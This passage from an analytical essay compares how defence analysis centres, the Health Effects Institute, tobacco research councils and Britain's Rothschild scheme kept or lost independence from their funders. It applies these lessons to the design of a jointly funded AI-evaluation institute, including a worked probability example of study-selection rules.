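These are RAND's own stories in a volume celebrating fifty years of partnership, and such volumes cover the bold studies that survived. Builder acknowledges that the Air Force was not the only restraint. He says innovators also faced resistance from colleagues whose expertise they threatened and from managers nervous about challenging clients. Ideas that failed at that stage never led to a dispute with the Air Force that a historian could find. Herman Kahn, one of RAND's best-known strategists, left in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute and told interviewers that RAND was becoming a captive of its client. He had his own reasons to say this because he was starting a rival organisation, but his complaint fits Builder's description quite well.

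### The Army and the Operations Research Office

The Army set up its own body in 1948 under a contract with Johns Hopkins University. The Army hoped that a university would attract good minds and give them intellectual independence, although the body never worked on the campus. A colonel with a small staff usually served as the Army's senior adviser there.

*Operations Research* (1948), a notice in Physics Today, described a wide remit for the new office, covering weapons development, strategy, tactics and logistics. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, many of the researchers thought they were there to explore every aspect of warfare and its long-range implications, while the Army appeared to be mainly interested in logistics and supply. The same history suggests, partly from the list of reports the office produced, that the Army had little interest in studies of weapons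 in combat. That is hard to reconcile with the office's work in the Korean War, when its analysts tried to inspect every destroyed enemy tank to learn what had knocked it out. A list of reports also can't show whose preferences shaped it. Still, the Army apparently never settled its internal arguments about the office's independence, as the Air Force had done for RAND at the outset.

The relationship ended in 1961, and the accounts of how it ended differ:

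- The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the Army wanted to remove the director, Ellis Johnson, and that Johns Hopkins refused to dismiss him under pressure. The two then agreed to end the contract.
- The Dupuy Institute's *Historians and the Early Era of U.S. Army Operations Research* (2019) quotes the historian Shrader, who lists the Army's continued distrust of analysts, doubts about the timeliness and focus of studies, and the office's ever-expanding interests. Above all these he puts Johnson's irascible personality.
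- INFORMS's *Operations Research Office/RAC* emphasises publicity. Classified work from a summer programme for high-school students became public, and the Washington Post ran the headline "A-Attack to Kill 80%, 11 Boy Scientists Predict". Johnson's openness with the press also annoyed the Army. In this version the Army decided not to renew the contract, and Johnson's resignation followed.

None of these accounts attributes the closure to a single unwelcome finding. A dispute over the choice of studies clearly contributed, since Shrader's list includes both the focus of the work and its growing scope. The personal explanation may well be right, but a director who insists on studying what the client would rather leave alone will often seem irascible to the client, so it is hard to tell now how much of the quarrel was about his manners.

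The Army then created a nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation, whose initials, one senior analyst joked, stood for "Relax and Cooperate". The Army transferred the research programme, staff, leases and equipment to the new body. Almost everything carried over except the director and the university that had supported him. Employees kept their salaries and conditions, and only some resigned.

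Johns Hopkins protected Johnson from dismissal, as a host institution is supposed to, but this made little difference because the Army could end the contract and take its money and the whole staff elsewhere. Judging by the joke, the staff could learn from the episode without being penalized themselves.

### The Navy's analysts and their changing managers

The Navy worked harder than the Army to keep its wartime group running without a break. In November 1945 it persuaded a reluctant MIT to sponsor the analysts, who worked about 500 miles from the campus. The contract ran for three years, and the group shrank from about 80 scientists to about 25.

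The Navy's analysts planned to spend the first year after the war writing up their wartime work. The Navy instead sent them more new assignments than they could handle, though they still issued about 55 studies in 1946 and prepared basic texts on their methods. Reasonable requests from the client were enough to crowd out the analysts' own work, without anyone forbidding it.

In the 1950s the Navy created small separate groups for long-range questions. One never had more than eight scientists and closed in 1957. Another began in 1956 with a staff of two, amid talk of creating a "Navy RAND". A long-range studies institute followed in 1959. In 1962, when the institute had 43 scientists and the original group had 56, the Navy merged the surviving groups into the Center for Naval Analyses. A separate unit with its own budget seems a sensible way to protect long-range work from the pressure of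 daily requests, although the Office of Technology Assessment does not say this was the Navy's motive.

The Center for Naval Analyses changed managers several times while its work for the Navy continued. In 1983, when the University of Rochester was running it, the Navy held a competition among several institutions and chose the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded after leaving RAND. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions the competition in passing, without giving a reason for the change or connecting it with any critical study. It lists demonstrations against the center on Rochester's campus among the reasons such bodies generally moved away from universities, but does not say they prompted this switch.

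We can't tell from this evidence whether the Navy was punishing unwelcome work. A client can hold a competition because the contract is due for one, because it wants better management, or because it hopes a new manager will be more accommodating. The staff will notice the last possibility even if it isn't the real reason.

### An evaluator with several rival clients

The Office of the Secretary of Defense needed to compare weapons that the Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted for themselves. In 1947 the department set up a Weapons Systems Evaluation Group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the services' competing claims objectively. By the mid-1950s there was considerable concern about the group's performance. The department created the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1956 to support the group and recruit better scientists.

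The government group gave the institute its tasks, arranged its access to information, lent it officers, reviewed its finished work and controlled the distribution of that work. Their roles soon overlapped. One man was both the group's research director and the head of the institute division that worked for it. It became unclear who was responsible for a finished study, and Congressman Chester Holifield investigated.

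In late 1962 the two organisations agreed to end the double appointments and to keep the government's review board out of the institute's daily work. Many officers objected strongly, arguing that the studies would become less responsive to real needs and less secure, and that professional soldiers would lose influence over decisions about the weapons they would have to use. The department then restored some of the government group's control, but still moved the institute's division out of the Pentagon.

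The officers' complaint was partly about control, but it had merit, because an analyst who never talks to soldiers can easily misunderstand what they need a weapon to do. The reform tried to keep analysts in contact with soldiers while removing the client from the day-to-day analysis. It only partly succeeded because the clients had enough power to reopen the settlement.

### Analysts inside a weapons developer

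Israel appears to be an exception to the American move away from developers. Rafael, a weapons developer, houses the Center for Military Analyses (CEMA) and calls it a national excellence centre that supports defence and security decisions with quantitative methods. Over 45 years, CEMA has worked on the development and operation of weapon systems, the organisation of forces, civil defence and the protection of national infrastructure. Many of these subjects go well beyond Rafael's interest in selling weapons.

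There is no good public evidence that the armed forces, the defence ministry and Rafael shared CEMA's costs and each filled a reserved part of its programme. Such an arrangement would make CEMA a very useful precedent. In its description of CEMA, Rafael does not say who pays for the studies, who proposes them or who can refuse them, and it gives no example of a study that went against a Rafael product. CEMA's long life shows that an analysis centre can last inside a developer, but it does not show that the centre can stay independent there.

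Joint control of research exists elsewhere in Israeli defence. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Directorate of Defense Research & Development (DDR&D)* describes a joint body of the ministry and the armed forces, in which the minister appoints the director in coordination with the chief of the general staff. As described, two users of the research share control, and the developers have no part in it. Asaf also reports that the planning directorate, the air force, the navy and the research directorate have their own operational research or systems analysis units. If CEMA's work did favour Rafael, some of its readers would therefore have had their own analysts to check it.

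British and Canadian analysts worked closely with the American Army's office in Korea. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that British operational researchers analysed both the engineering of weapons and their use, so their work evidently covered questions that interested developers as well as users. The American history does not record whether any developer helped to steer their programme.

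### The American rules for federal research centres

RAND's Air Force work, the Center for Naval Analyses and the Institute for Defense Analyses all came to share a legal status. They are federally funded research and development centres, private bodies that a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor. For decades each sponsor made its own arrangements. The government issued a common policy in 1984 and later wrote it into its purchasing regulations. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the main terms as they stood in 1995:

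- The sponsor undertakes to provide reasonable continuity of support, as long as it still needs the centre.
- The centre gets unusual access to data from the government and its suppliers, including trade secrets.
- The centre may not compete for federal contracts, manufacture products or work for commercial clients. With small exceptions, the sponsor may not give it work that a company could do as effectively.
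- Congress limits how much defence money the centres can receive each year, and the Department of Defense divides the total among them.
- Every five years the government formally reviews whether it still needs each centre.

The access depends on the restrictions. A manufacturer has less to fear from showing its designs to analysts who can never bid against it, and an official has less reason to suspect that a recommendation is a sales pitch. The usual alternative is to have civil servants do the analysis, but according to the same history, they may find it difficult to criticise equipment that their own boss asked for.

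The rules do much less to limit the sponsor's influence. They require the centre to be objective and independent, but they also require it to disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and the sponsor assigns its work. If another office in the Department of Defense wants a study, it must find the money and then persuade the sponsor to assign it, so the sponsor has a say even over studies it would not pay for.

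In 1995 less than a tenth of the defence centres' funding had its own line in the budget. Most came from the appropriations for the programmes that the centres were working on. These figures include laboratories and engineering centres, so the study centres may have had a different mix. But where programmes did fund a study centre, the money for a study could come from the programme whose future depended on the result, even though the centre had a secure long-term agreement.

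The ban on competing can also make a centre more dependent on its sponsor. Without commercial clients, the centre is free of their influence, but it has few other sources of funding if the sponsor withdraws. The five-year review gives analysts some time in which a single bad report need not threaten the centre, but they also know that a decision is coming. More than 60 defence centres had lost the status by 1995, though most continued in another form. The histories don't show how often centres lost it because a sponsor disliked a finding.

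The Air Force put RAND in California so that officers in Washington would not interrupt it with routine requests. Under the 1990 purchasing regulations, by contrast, a sponsor's relationship with its centre was supposed to provide a quick response capability, among other things. Clients have good reason to want quick answers, since an answer that arrives after the decision is useless. However, each urgent job takes people away from slower work, as the Navy's analysts discovered in 1946.

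### What protected the analysts

RAND and the Army's office are the most useful pair to compare. Both began work in 1948 in the form they would keep, each served one branch of the armed forces, and both wanted to study war very broadly. Only RAND lasted. Nobody can isolate the cause from two cases, especially when one director was famously difficult, but some differences plausibly mattered.

The Air Force had accepted RAND's broad remit before the disagreements began, so a RAND analyst who changed the question could claim to be doing the job. Johnson's researchers had a broad remit on paper, but their client apparently wanted something narrower. RAND's trustees also controlled the organisation, including its staff. To get rid of RAND's director, the Air Force would have had to persuade the trustees, or build a replacement and hope that the analysts would move. The Army did the second to Johns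 Hopkins in a few months, so independent ownership is not a complete defence, but the university had little stake in an off-campus office and apparently did not try to keep it.

Having other clients also helped RAND, at least later. In the 1994 fiscal year, Air Force studies brought in about $24 million of its $108 million income, and two other RAND centres, for the Army and the Department of Defense, brought in another $44 million. RAND's *Our History* also describes decades of work on housing, health insurance and city services. The Center for Naval Analyses, by contrast, got nearly all of its $50 million from the Department of Defense. RAND could have survived losing any one sponsor, though painfully. But most of its money still came from the Department of Defense, whose offices may dislike the same finding.

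Prestige and goodwill protected the analysts less reliably, even at Johns Hopkins, which had plenty of prestige. RAND credits its long relationship with the Air Force to trust. That seems partly right, since the Air Force kept paying for advice that annoyed it. But trust depends on the people in charge, and a new general or secretary may not feel bound by it.

The most direct protection for studies that no client had requested was a fee that some centres charged above the cost of their contracts. The Office of Technology Assessment says that these fees made possible "a small but important amount of independent research". In the 1950s RAND was already paying for some research of its own from contract earnings, so this research depended on what was left over from work for clients. Critics attacked the fees as improper for nonprofits, and Congress later limited their use. Britain's Rothschild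 surcharge and the laboratory-directed research of American national laboratories would make money for independent research a recognised part of the budget.

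## The Health Effects Institute and equal funding by regulator and industry

Each of the American defence centres depended mainly on one sponsor, which was usually also the client for its studies. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and vehicle manufacturers founded the Health Effects Institute together in 1980 and agreed to split its core funding about equally. The institute, a nonprofit set up to study how exhaust affects people's health, still operates in Boston. It is the closest civilian precedent for an evaluation body funded by both its client and the developers, and some proposals for AI evaluation are now partly based on it.

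### Why the two sides wanted it

Dan Greenbaum, then the institute's president, described its origins in a talk to the US National Academies, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). By his account, 1977 additions to the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA had poor relations, and each produced research to defend its own position, which did little to advance understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives looked for a way to produce science that both sides could trust.

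The companies would have had to pay for research anyway, which probably made a joint body easier to accept. The EPA would have had reason to doubt tests the companies ran themselves, and the companies could have challenged the EPA's own tests whenever a new rule appeared.

A dispute over carbon monoxide soon showed that the EPA needed outside research. The agency wanted to revise its carbon monoxide standards and relied heavily on the work of one scientist, Dr Aronow. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that a review committee examined his work in 1983 and concluded that the EPA could not rely on his data. That left a single study from 1973 to support the proposal. The committee recommended that other independent groups do similar research, and the Health Effects Institute later paid for a carbon monoxide experiment on heart patients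 at several medical centres.

### From the five-year plan to the published report

The sponsors' most important power is over who sits on the board. Greenbaum says that the EPA administrator and the core industry sponsors both approve its members, so each side can in effect block anyone it thinks favours the other. The Health Effects Institute's directors include deans of public health schools, a former head of a scientific society, an investment manager, and a professor of planning who also chairs a large motoring club.

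The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. Candidates must disclose their interests, and under the Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy, the board decides whether it can manage any conflicts. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* and lists of members show that in 2025 the Research Committee had 11 members and the Review Committee had nine. All 20 worked at universities, and nobody sat on both committees.

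The industry's contribution came from 24 companies in 1986, and the 2025 report lists 19, including Ford, Toyota and the engine maker Cummins. The institute's published accounts give industry contributions as a single sum, so they do not show how much each company pays or how that amount is set. If a company can choose its own contribution each year, it can cut it after a report it dislikes. A formula fixed in advance, for example one based on sales, would prevent that. Even without a formula, a single company out of 19 has little leverage unless it pays far more than the rest.

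The Health Effects Institute writes a strategic plan every five years, and this is the sponsors' main chance to influence what it studies. The institute consults the EPA and the companies on the plan, along with scientists and other organisations. Sponsors' employees may also sit on groups that advise on technical matters such as new fuels, as long as those groups do not select, oversee or review studies. No sponsor has a share of the programme reserved for its own proposals.

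The Research Committee turns the plan into calls for proposals. The record of the EPA's current grant in HigherGov, a database of American government awards, describes the process. The institute expects to issue about one call a year and fund four to eight studies from each. Outside experts assess the applications, the committee chooses among them, and the board gives final approval after examining how the committee made its choice. The committee then oversees the studies while they are under way.

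The Research Committee picks each study, advises the researchers and may defend the study for several years, so its members naturally want to believe that they chose well. The Review Committee takes no part in this, so it can judge the finished study with less at stake. The Health Effects Institute says it keeps the committees apart for much the same reason, so that it can guide research and still offer credible criticism of it.

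The researchers may publish in journals, but they must also write a full report of every analysis they performed. The Review Committee writes a commentary on the report's strengths and weaknesses, and the institute publishes the two together whatever the findings. The institute also has access to all the underlying data.

These rules address two problems from the drug trials. Sponsors cannot withhold a study, so they cannot publish selectively, which was the main source of the bias Oostrom found. A researcher at the institute can still overstate a result in the conclusions, but the committee's criticism appears in the same volume.

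The institute takes no positions on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board worried people would read later results as support for any position the institute had already taken.

It also helps that the sponsors don't control most of the evidence. A scientist doesn't need a carmaker's permission to measure the air beside a motorway or compare death rates between cities. This makes it much easier to leave carmakers out of the choice of studies, since they cannot easily block a study once it has been chosen.

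### What the first outside review found

Congress asked GAO to examine the institute a few years after it began work. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that the institute was doing high-quality research and that there was no reason to stop the funding. Officials from both the EPA and the industry considered its work credible and objective. Because the companies matched the federal money, the EPA got two dollars' worth of research for every dollar it spent.

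This result was encouraging but early. The institute had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed only four. The favourable opinions also came from the two sponsors, which had not yet had to accept many findings.

GAO's one reservation was about the relevance of the research, at least 44% of which the EPA considered highly relevant to current questions of regulation and policy. GAO suggested that more open dialogue between the agency and the institute could increase the number of projects that both thought relevant. A sponsor that provides half the funding can reasonably expect useful research, but this dialogue would also give the EPA more influence over what the institute studied, and the companies were entitled to ask for similar dialogue.

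### The reanalysis of the particle studies

The institute's hardest test came after two studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and published their results in 1993. Two years later, a second team reported on more than half a million adults, using American Cancer Society data. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies when it set its first standards for fine particles, which imposed large costs on power companies, vehicle makers and other industries.

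Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the studies and demanded the data. The Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to release individual records. Greenbaum says that the EPA, the industry and Congress all then called for a reanalysis by the institute, so each side had asked for it before anyone knew the result.

The institute set up an expert panel to oversee the project, and a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa carried it out with access to all the data. The team first checked samples of the records against original documents, such as questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. It then tried different statistical models and added possible explanations that the first researchers had not considered. A separate panel from the Review Committee examined the work before publication in 2000.

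The records were generally of high quality, and the original estimates barely changed. In the original Harvard analysis, people in the most polluted city were 26% more likely to die during the study than people in the least polluted one. Krewski's team calculated 28%. For the Cancer Society data, the estimate rose from 17% to 18%.

The second stage showed that the association was stronger among people with less education. Sulphur dioxide also appeared to be linked with deaths, so fine particles might not have been responsible for the whole effect. The institute published these findings along with the rest, even though critics of the standards could use them.

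The reanalysis settled most of the argument about whether the original researchers had handled their data properly, but it did not persuade everyone to accept the regulations. Some opponents turned to disputing whether particles caused the deaths or whether the benefits justified the cost. Others kept demanding the raw data. A House committee subpoenaed the EPA for it in 2013, and in 2018 the agency itself proposed to restrict its use of studies whose underlying data were not public. A court struck down the final version of that rule in 2021.

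The reanalysis is good evidence of the institute's independence, because an institute with half its core money from vehicle makers confirmed findings that would cost them money. It is weaker evidence of how the institute treats results that the EPA would dislike. Greenbaum gives two later examples of work the institute published, one with results that suited the industry and one with results that supported stricter regulation. In the first, an experiment in which nearly 90 older adults breathed ozone found little sign of effects on the heart and blood vessels at the levels tested. In the second, three teams studied exposure to low levels of pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, and found links with mortality even where the air met existing standards.

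### The tobacco industry's research bodies

The tobacco industry had already shown that good scientists and formal peer review aren't enough to keep a body independent. In 1954 American cigarette companies announced that they would pay for research into smoking and health through a new committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. The committee had a Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers and gave grants to scientists at good universities.

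Much of this research was sound, but a large part dealt with the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, or with causes other than smoking. The companies could point to the grants as evidence that they were looking for the truth and that the question remained open. This was agenda bias, and a reviewer reading the papers one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

The companies could also bypass their own advisers. The council funded "special projects" that industry lawyers helped select, without the advisory board's usual review. Some of the money supported scientists who could be useful in court. A later industry body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, worked on subjects related to second-hand smoke. It also used outside scientific reviewers, but its board of company executives could approve some projects directly. The tobacco companies agreed to close both bodies in their 1998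 settlement with the American states. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had used the council in a long campaign to deceive the public.

The council and the Health Effects Institute both gave company money to university scientists under the eye of an expert committee, but they differed in several other respects:

- Tobacco companies were the council's only payers. The institute also had a regulator as a sponsor, with its own staff of scientists and a reason to object if the programme avoided the effects of exhaust.
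- The industry set up the council and controlled who ran it. Vehicle companies can agree or object to the institute's directors, but so can the EPA, and neither approves the committee members.
- Lawyers could get a study paid for outside the council's scientific review. The institute's normal procedure has no such route for a sponsor.
- The institute requires a full report of each study and publishes its own criticism. The council had no comparable obligation to put every result before the public with an independent commentary.

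We can't tell from one success and one failure which of these mattered most. The companies' motives also differed, because cigarette makers faced evidence that could have destroyed their main product, while carmakers could comply with tighter emission limits and keep selling cars. But the lawyers' route around the council's advisers is strong evidence that a good committee is not enough, since the lawyers would have got their projects even if the advisers had judged every application perfectly.

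### The case against the institute

Critics of industry funding can fairly object that the institute lends credibility to companies whose products it studies. The sponsors approve the board, comment on the plan, and can decline to renew their support every five years. Because the regulator and industry must both accept the board, they may choose one that neither finds threatening. The institute could then produce excellent studies while avoiding a question that would upset both funders.

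Greenbaum replies that sponsors have input into priorities but no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. This addresses the worry about biased results well, but it addresses the choice of questions less well, because the Research Committee issues its calls within priorities that the sponsors helped to shape. The other groups consulted on the plan provide some protection, but they pay for none of the core programme and so cannot threaten to withdraw funding.

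Another complaint is that further research can delay regulation. Companies that want to postpone a rule often welcome more research, and three years passed between the particle standards and the published reanalysis. Defenders can answer that the dispute would have continued anyway, probably for longer, if no trusted body had checked the data. That seems right for the particle studies. This defense would be less convincing if sponsors could demand a reanalysis of every unwelcome finding, but the institute has done such large reanalyses only occasionally.

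Industry critics worry instead that the institute favors the regulator, which traditionally provided half its core money. Many of the scientists who study air pollution have also received EPA grants, but excluding them all would leave few people who know the subject. The institute therefore relies on disclosure, separate committees and access to data for other researchers, so critics can check the work even if they distrust the people who did it.

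Finally, because the institute refuses to take positions, officials and companies are free to ignore or misdescribe its findings. Greenbaum says the institute will have failed if nobody uses its work to make better decisions. But if it recommended a particular limit, one sponsor would very likely see it as an opponent, and the EPA already has its own staff to decide on limits.

### Extending the model to oil and gas

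The institute has since applied the same design to a second industry through HEI Energy, its programme on energy production. The programme's first subject was the effects of oil and gas development on nearby communities. According to HEI Energy's *Our mission*, government agencies, the oil and gas industry and foundations jointly fund the programme. It has its own research and review committees, under the institute's board. HEI Energy says that its sponsors take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating the studies it funds.

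Its first research reports came out in 2025, and some of the findings were awkward for oil companies. A study led by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto found that oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. A study of drinking water found small increases in barium and strontium in some areas, linked with leaks or spills. Another team's measurements in Colorado were more reassuring for companies that follow the state's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes, since they suggested that the rule helps to limit harmful exposure.

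The annual report's list of peer reviewers for the energy programme in 2025 fits less comfortably with the separation from sponsors, because it includes employees of ExxonMobil Biomedical Sciences and the American Petroleum Institute. Both ExxonMobil and the petroleum institute are financial supporters. The list also includes an EPA scientist, a state regulator and a member of a community organisation in Pennsylvania. It does not show what each person reviewed, which may have been a survey of existing literature and not one of the funded studies. A resident who already distrusts the oil industry will probably still want to know, and a short public note could list who reviewed which report.

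### The balance of money in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's support was steady for a long time. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2013) reports $25 million for 2010 to 2015, and the EPA gave the same amount for the next five years. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* reports another $25 million for April 2020 to March 2025. Inflation reduced what each grant could buy, but the institute could plan on about $5 million a year.

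The next grant did not begin until September 2025, five months after the old one ended, and it is for $15 million over five years. That is $3 million a year, a cut of 40% before inflation. The institute's accounts, which run to the end of June, already show the change:

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
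| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Everything else | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* still describes the funding as typically balanced between the EPA and the vehicle industry. If the first two rows of the table are counted as the core funding, the EPA's share fell from 45% to 30% in a year. The EPA's true share could be a little higher, because the industry row may include some oil company money. The gap between grants explains part of the fall, but if industry contributions stay where they are, the new grant will bring the EPA's share back to only about 36%.

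Total income hardly changed, because the energy contracts made up the difference. But these contracts are tied to particular work and can't simply replace core funding for research on vehicle emissions. The institute also spent $2.5 million more than it received, after a deficit of $2.2 million the year before. At the end of June 2025, it had $2.1 million in net assets without donor restrictions, equal to about seven weeks of spending.

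The EPA could still withdraw more funding. It has formally committed to the new grant, but Reilly (2025) reports in *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence* that the agency ended many research grants midstream that spring because they no longer fitted the administration's priorities. The EPA also confirmed plans to dissolve its Office of Research and Development, which had long handled the partnership. The new money comes from the agency's Office of Air and Radiation, which has branches for air-quality standards and vehicles.

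In May 2026 three environmental groups asked the EPA for documents about another cancelled project, according to NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026). They said that the agency had ended, without public notice or explanation, a multi-year contract on the combined effects of pollution and other threats to health. HEI Energy had published a guide to studying such combined effects the year before. There is no sign that the EPA has objected to that guide, but the institute's staff can see that the agency has dropped work elsewhere on a subject they study.

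If the EPA stopped paying, the institute would lose more than half its income. On the 2025 figures, nearly 90% of what remained would come from industry. Its funding would then resemble that of the Council for Tobacco Research, though it would still have its committees and its rule of publishing everything. Those protections might last for years, but no regulator would be paying for the core programme, and it is unclear who would balance the companies' say over new directors. If the companies left instead, the EPA would supply over 90% of the remaining income, and industry would have much less reason to accept the next reanalysis.

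Equal payments would not restore the balance if the two payers came to want the same thing. The 1980 arrangement worked partly because the regulator and the companies disagreed, so each watched for favours to the other. There are signs that they now disagree less. The official record of the new grant lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" alongside clean air among the EPA goals it serves. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that the agency's administrator filled long-vacant seats on its main scientific committee for air quality with industry representatives and others, but no academic researchers. Cleanfax's *New EPA Budget at All-Time Low*, citing NBC News, reports that the EPA will stop calculating the deaths and health costs avoided by rules that reduce fine particles and ozone.

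The institute has continued to publish findings that support regulation. One of its 2025 studies concluded that national limits on tailpipe emissions have probably helped reduce harm to newborns. Neither the companies that must meet those limits nor an administration that wants to relax environmental rules had an obvious reason to want that result. But the study began under the earlier plan and grant, and the first studies chosen entirely under the new ones won't appear for several years.

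## Dividing the work programme into reserved shares

The Health Effects Institute can choose its studies without its sponsors' involvement partly because its researchers seldom need the sponsors' cooperation. The AI-testing institute in the first section's example depends on developers and hospitals for information, and they will probably expect a say in what it studies.

A health ministry pays half of that institute's budget and three companies pay the other half. The institute will always have more possible studies than it can fund. It could require both sides to agree to each study, let a neutral committee choose all the studies, or give each side a part of the programme to fill as it likes.

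### Consent, a committee or shares

If both sides must agree to a study, neither can easily disown the result. The reanalysis of the particle studies had this advantage, but each side in that dispute could hope to be proved right. A funder that expects an unfavourable result will refuse, and outsiders may never learn that the study was proposed.

A funder can also bargain with its right to refuse. Hansard (1977), the record of a House of Lords debate, includes a story Lord Kennet had heard about a committee of European governments that chose joint research projects. A British official sent in his country's ranked priorities and expected the committee to combine everyone's rankings. At the meeting, another delegation offered to back each country's second choice if that country supported the delegation's first choice, which it would not name until the country agreed. The story is second-hand,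 but it shows how a study can win approval for reasons unrelated to its value.

A neutral committee removes the funders' vetoes and most of the bargaining. Kalkar and colleagues propose such a committee for awarding evaluation work, with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest. Companies could give technical advice but not vote. But a client with an urgent decision can't be sure of getting a study. *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (Parker, 2016) gives a British example, based on Parker's career as a government scientist and on earlier history. In the 1960s the Ministry of Agriculture complained that the Agricultural Research Council, which wanted scientists to control their own research, did not respond to what the ministry and farmers needed.

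This kind of neglect is hard to prove from a budget, though. According to Hansard's *Government Research and Development*, Lord Rothschild, who had reported to the government on the subject in 1971, told a parliamentary committee that molecular biology had received £867,000 in a year when research on ageing got £14,000. Another witness later corrected the ageing figure to many times that amount, and Lord Shackleton pointed out that molecular biology might itself bear on ageing.

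Each party could use its reserved share for studies that the other parties cannot veto. The ministry could study questions it must settle this year. The companies might want to study a fault they have noticed in their own logs, which no outsider would know to look for. The institute would use its own-initiative share for studies such as a comparison of mistakes across all three companies' models.

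The main disadvantage of reserved shares is that nobody plans the programme as a whole. Two parties may pay for nearly the same study, and a subject that interests none of them will not be studied. Developers are also guaranteed room for studies that they expect to favour their products. The institute can combine shares with a committee, for example by having outside scientists choose the own-initiative studies so that the director does not decide alone.

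### An illustration with probabilities

These figures are invented to show how the rules differ. Suppose someone suggests a study of how often the models give harmful doses for children, and the study could delay the ministry's rollout. The ministry would support it with probability 0.6, the companies with probability 0.1 and the institute's staff with probability 0.5. Assume for now that their decisions are statistically independent.

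If both funders must consent, the chance that the study happens is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. If each funder has a reserved share, the study fails only when both decline to propose it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so the chance that the study happens is 0.64. If there is also an own-initiative share, the study fails only when all three parties decline. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.18, so the chance that the study happens rises to 0.82. If a neutral committee with the same inclinations as the institute's staff decided instead, the chance would be 0.5.

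Most of the improvement comes from removing the companies' veto, since the ministry acting alone would already give 0.6. The companies' own share adds only 0.04 here, but it is worth having for other studies and because companies that get something they want are more likely to keep paying.

The assumption of independence is too optimistic. Ministry officials, company engineers and institute staff read many of the same papers and may have trained at the same universities, so a question that doesn't occur to one of them may not occur to the others. Suppose that a quarter of awkward studies occur to none of the parties, but each party's overall chance of supporting an awkward study stays the same. Each party must then be more likely to support the remaining studies, with probabilities of about 0.8, 0.13 and 0.67. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which the companies and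 the institute only support studies that the ministry would also support.

| Rule | Independent decisions | A quarter of awkward studies occur to nobody | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both funders must consent | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Each funder has a reserved share | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The institute has a share too | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The own-initiative share raises the chance by 0.18 if the parties decide independently, by about 0.09 with the blind spot, and by nothing if the overlap is complete. Reserved shares still do far better than joint consent in every column. But the institute gets much less from its own share if its staff think like the people who pay them. A bigger share would not fix that, but hiring a nurse from a children's ward or inviting questions from pharmacists and patients might help.

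The illustration also assumes that a party will pay for any study it supports. In practice the ministry might approve of the children's study and still rank it eighth when it can afford only five studies, so the real chances under reserved shares would be lower.

### The Rothschild report and its surcharge

Britain tried something close to a client's reserved share in the 1970s. Lord Rothschild, who headed the government's think tank, argued in a 1971 report that even very able scientists were less qualified to judge the nation's needs than the people responsible for meeting them. Each department should therefore act as a customer for applied research and say what it wanted. Then, in the words Parker quotes, "the contractor does it (if he can); and the customer pays". The arrangement would not cover basic research.

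Rothschild proposed giving the departments part of the money that three research councils received through the education department. The Agricultural Research Council would lose 77% of its education department money, the Natural Environment Research Council 50% and the Medical Research Council 25%. The government accepted the principle but cut the transfers by roughly 30%. Davies's *Rothschild reversed* puts the agricultural council's eventual loss at £10 million, or 53% of its budget.

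The government published Rothschild's report together with a rival one from a group under Sir Frederick Dainton. Dainton's group accepted some contract work but wanted to link the councils to the departments mainly by putting strong departmental representatives on the councils' committees. So the British argument was partly about whether a client should have representatives on committees or its own money to spend.

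Rothschild wanted contractors to do some work beyond what their customers ordered. His report provided for a 10% surcharge to pay for basic research, as Lord Bessborough reminded the Lords in the debate recorded by Hansard. On a £100,000 contract, the surcharge would add £10,000, or about 9% of the final bill.

In July 1974 a minister told Parliament that the government now commissioned applied research fully on the customer-contractor principle (Hansard, 1974). In 1977 Lord Kennet reported a common opinion that the principle worked best for the agricultural council, which had one ministry as its customer, and worst for the environmental council, which he believed had six. He had also heard of a research unit of ten people with five government customers. A 1979 government review of the principle was favourable overall.

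In medical research, however, the health department never really took control of its share. Its chief scientist at first had no executive authority and relied on scientific advisers, some of whom also did research for the department. A parliamentary committee found in 1979 that the department had largely let the Medical Research Council set the objectives and allocate the money for research the department was supposedly commissioning. In 1981 the department gave up commissioning biomedical research and returned £13.9 million. The council argued that officials could not be expected to know enough about the subject. Davies finds this only partly convincing and gives more weight to the role of senior medical administrators, who closed ranks and left control with the council. On either explanation, a client needs people who can work out what it wants to know, or the evaluator will end up deciding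 how the client's share is used.

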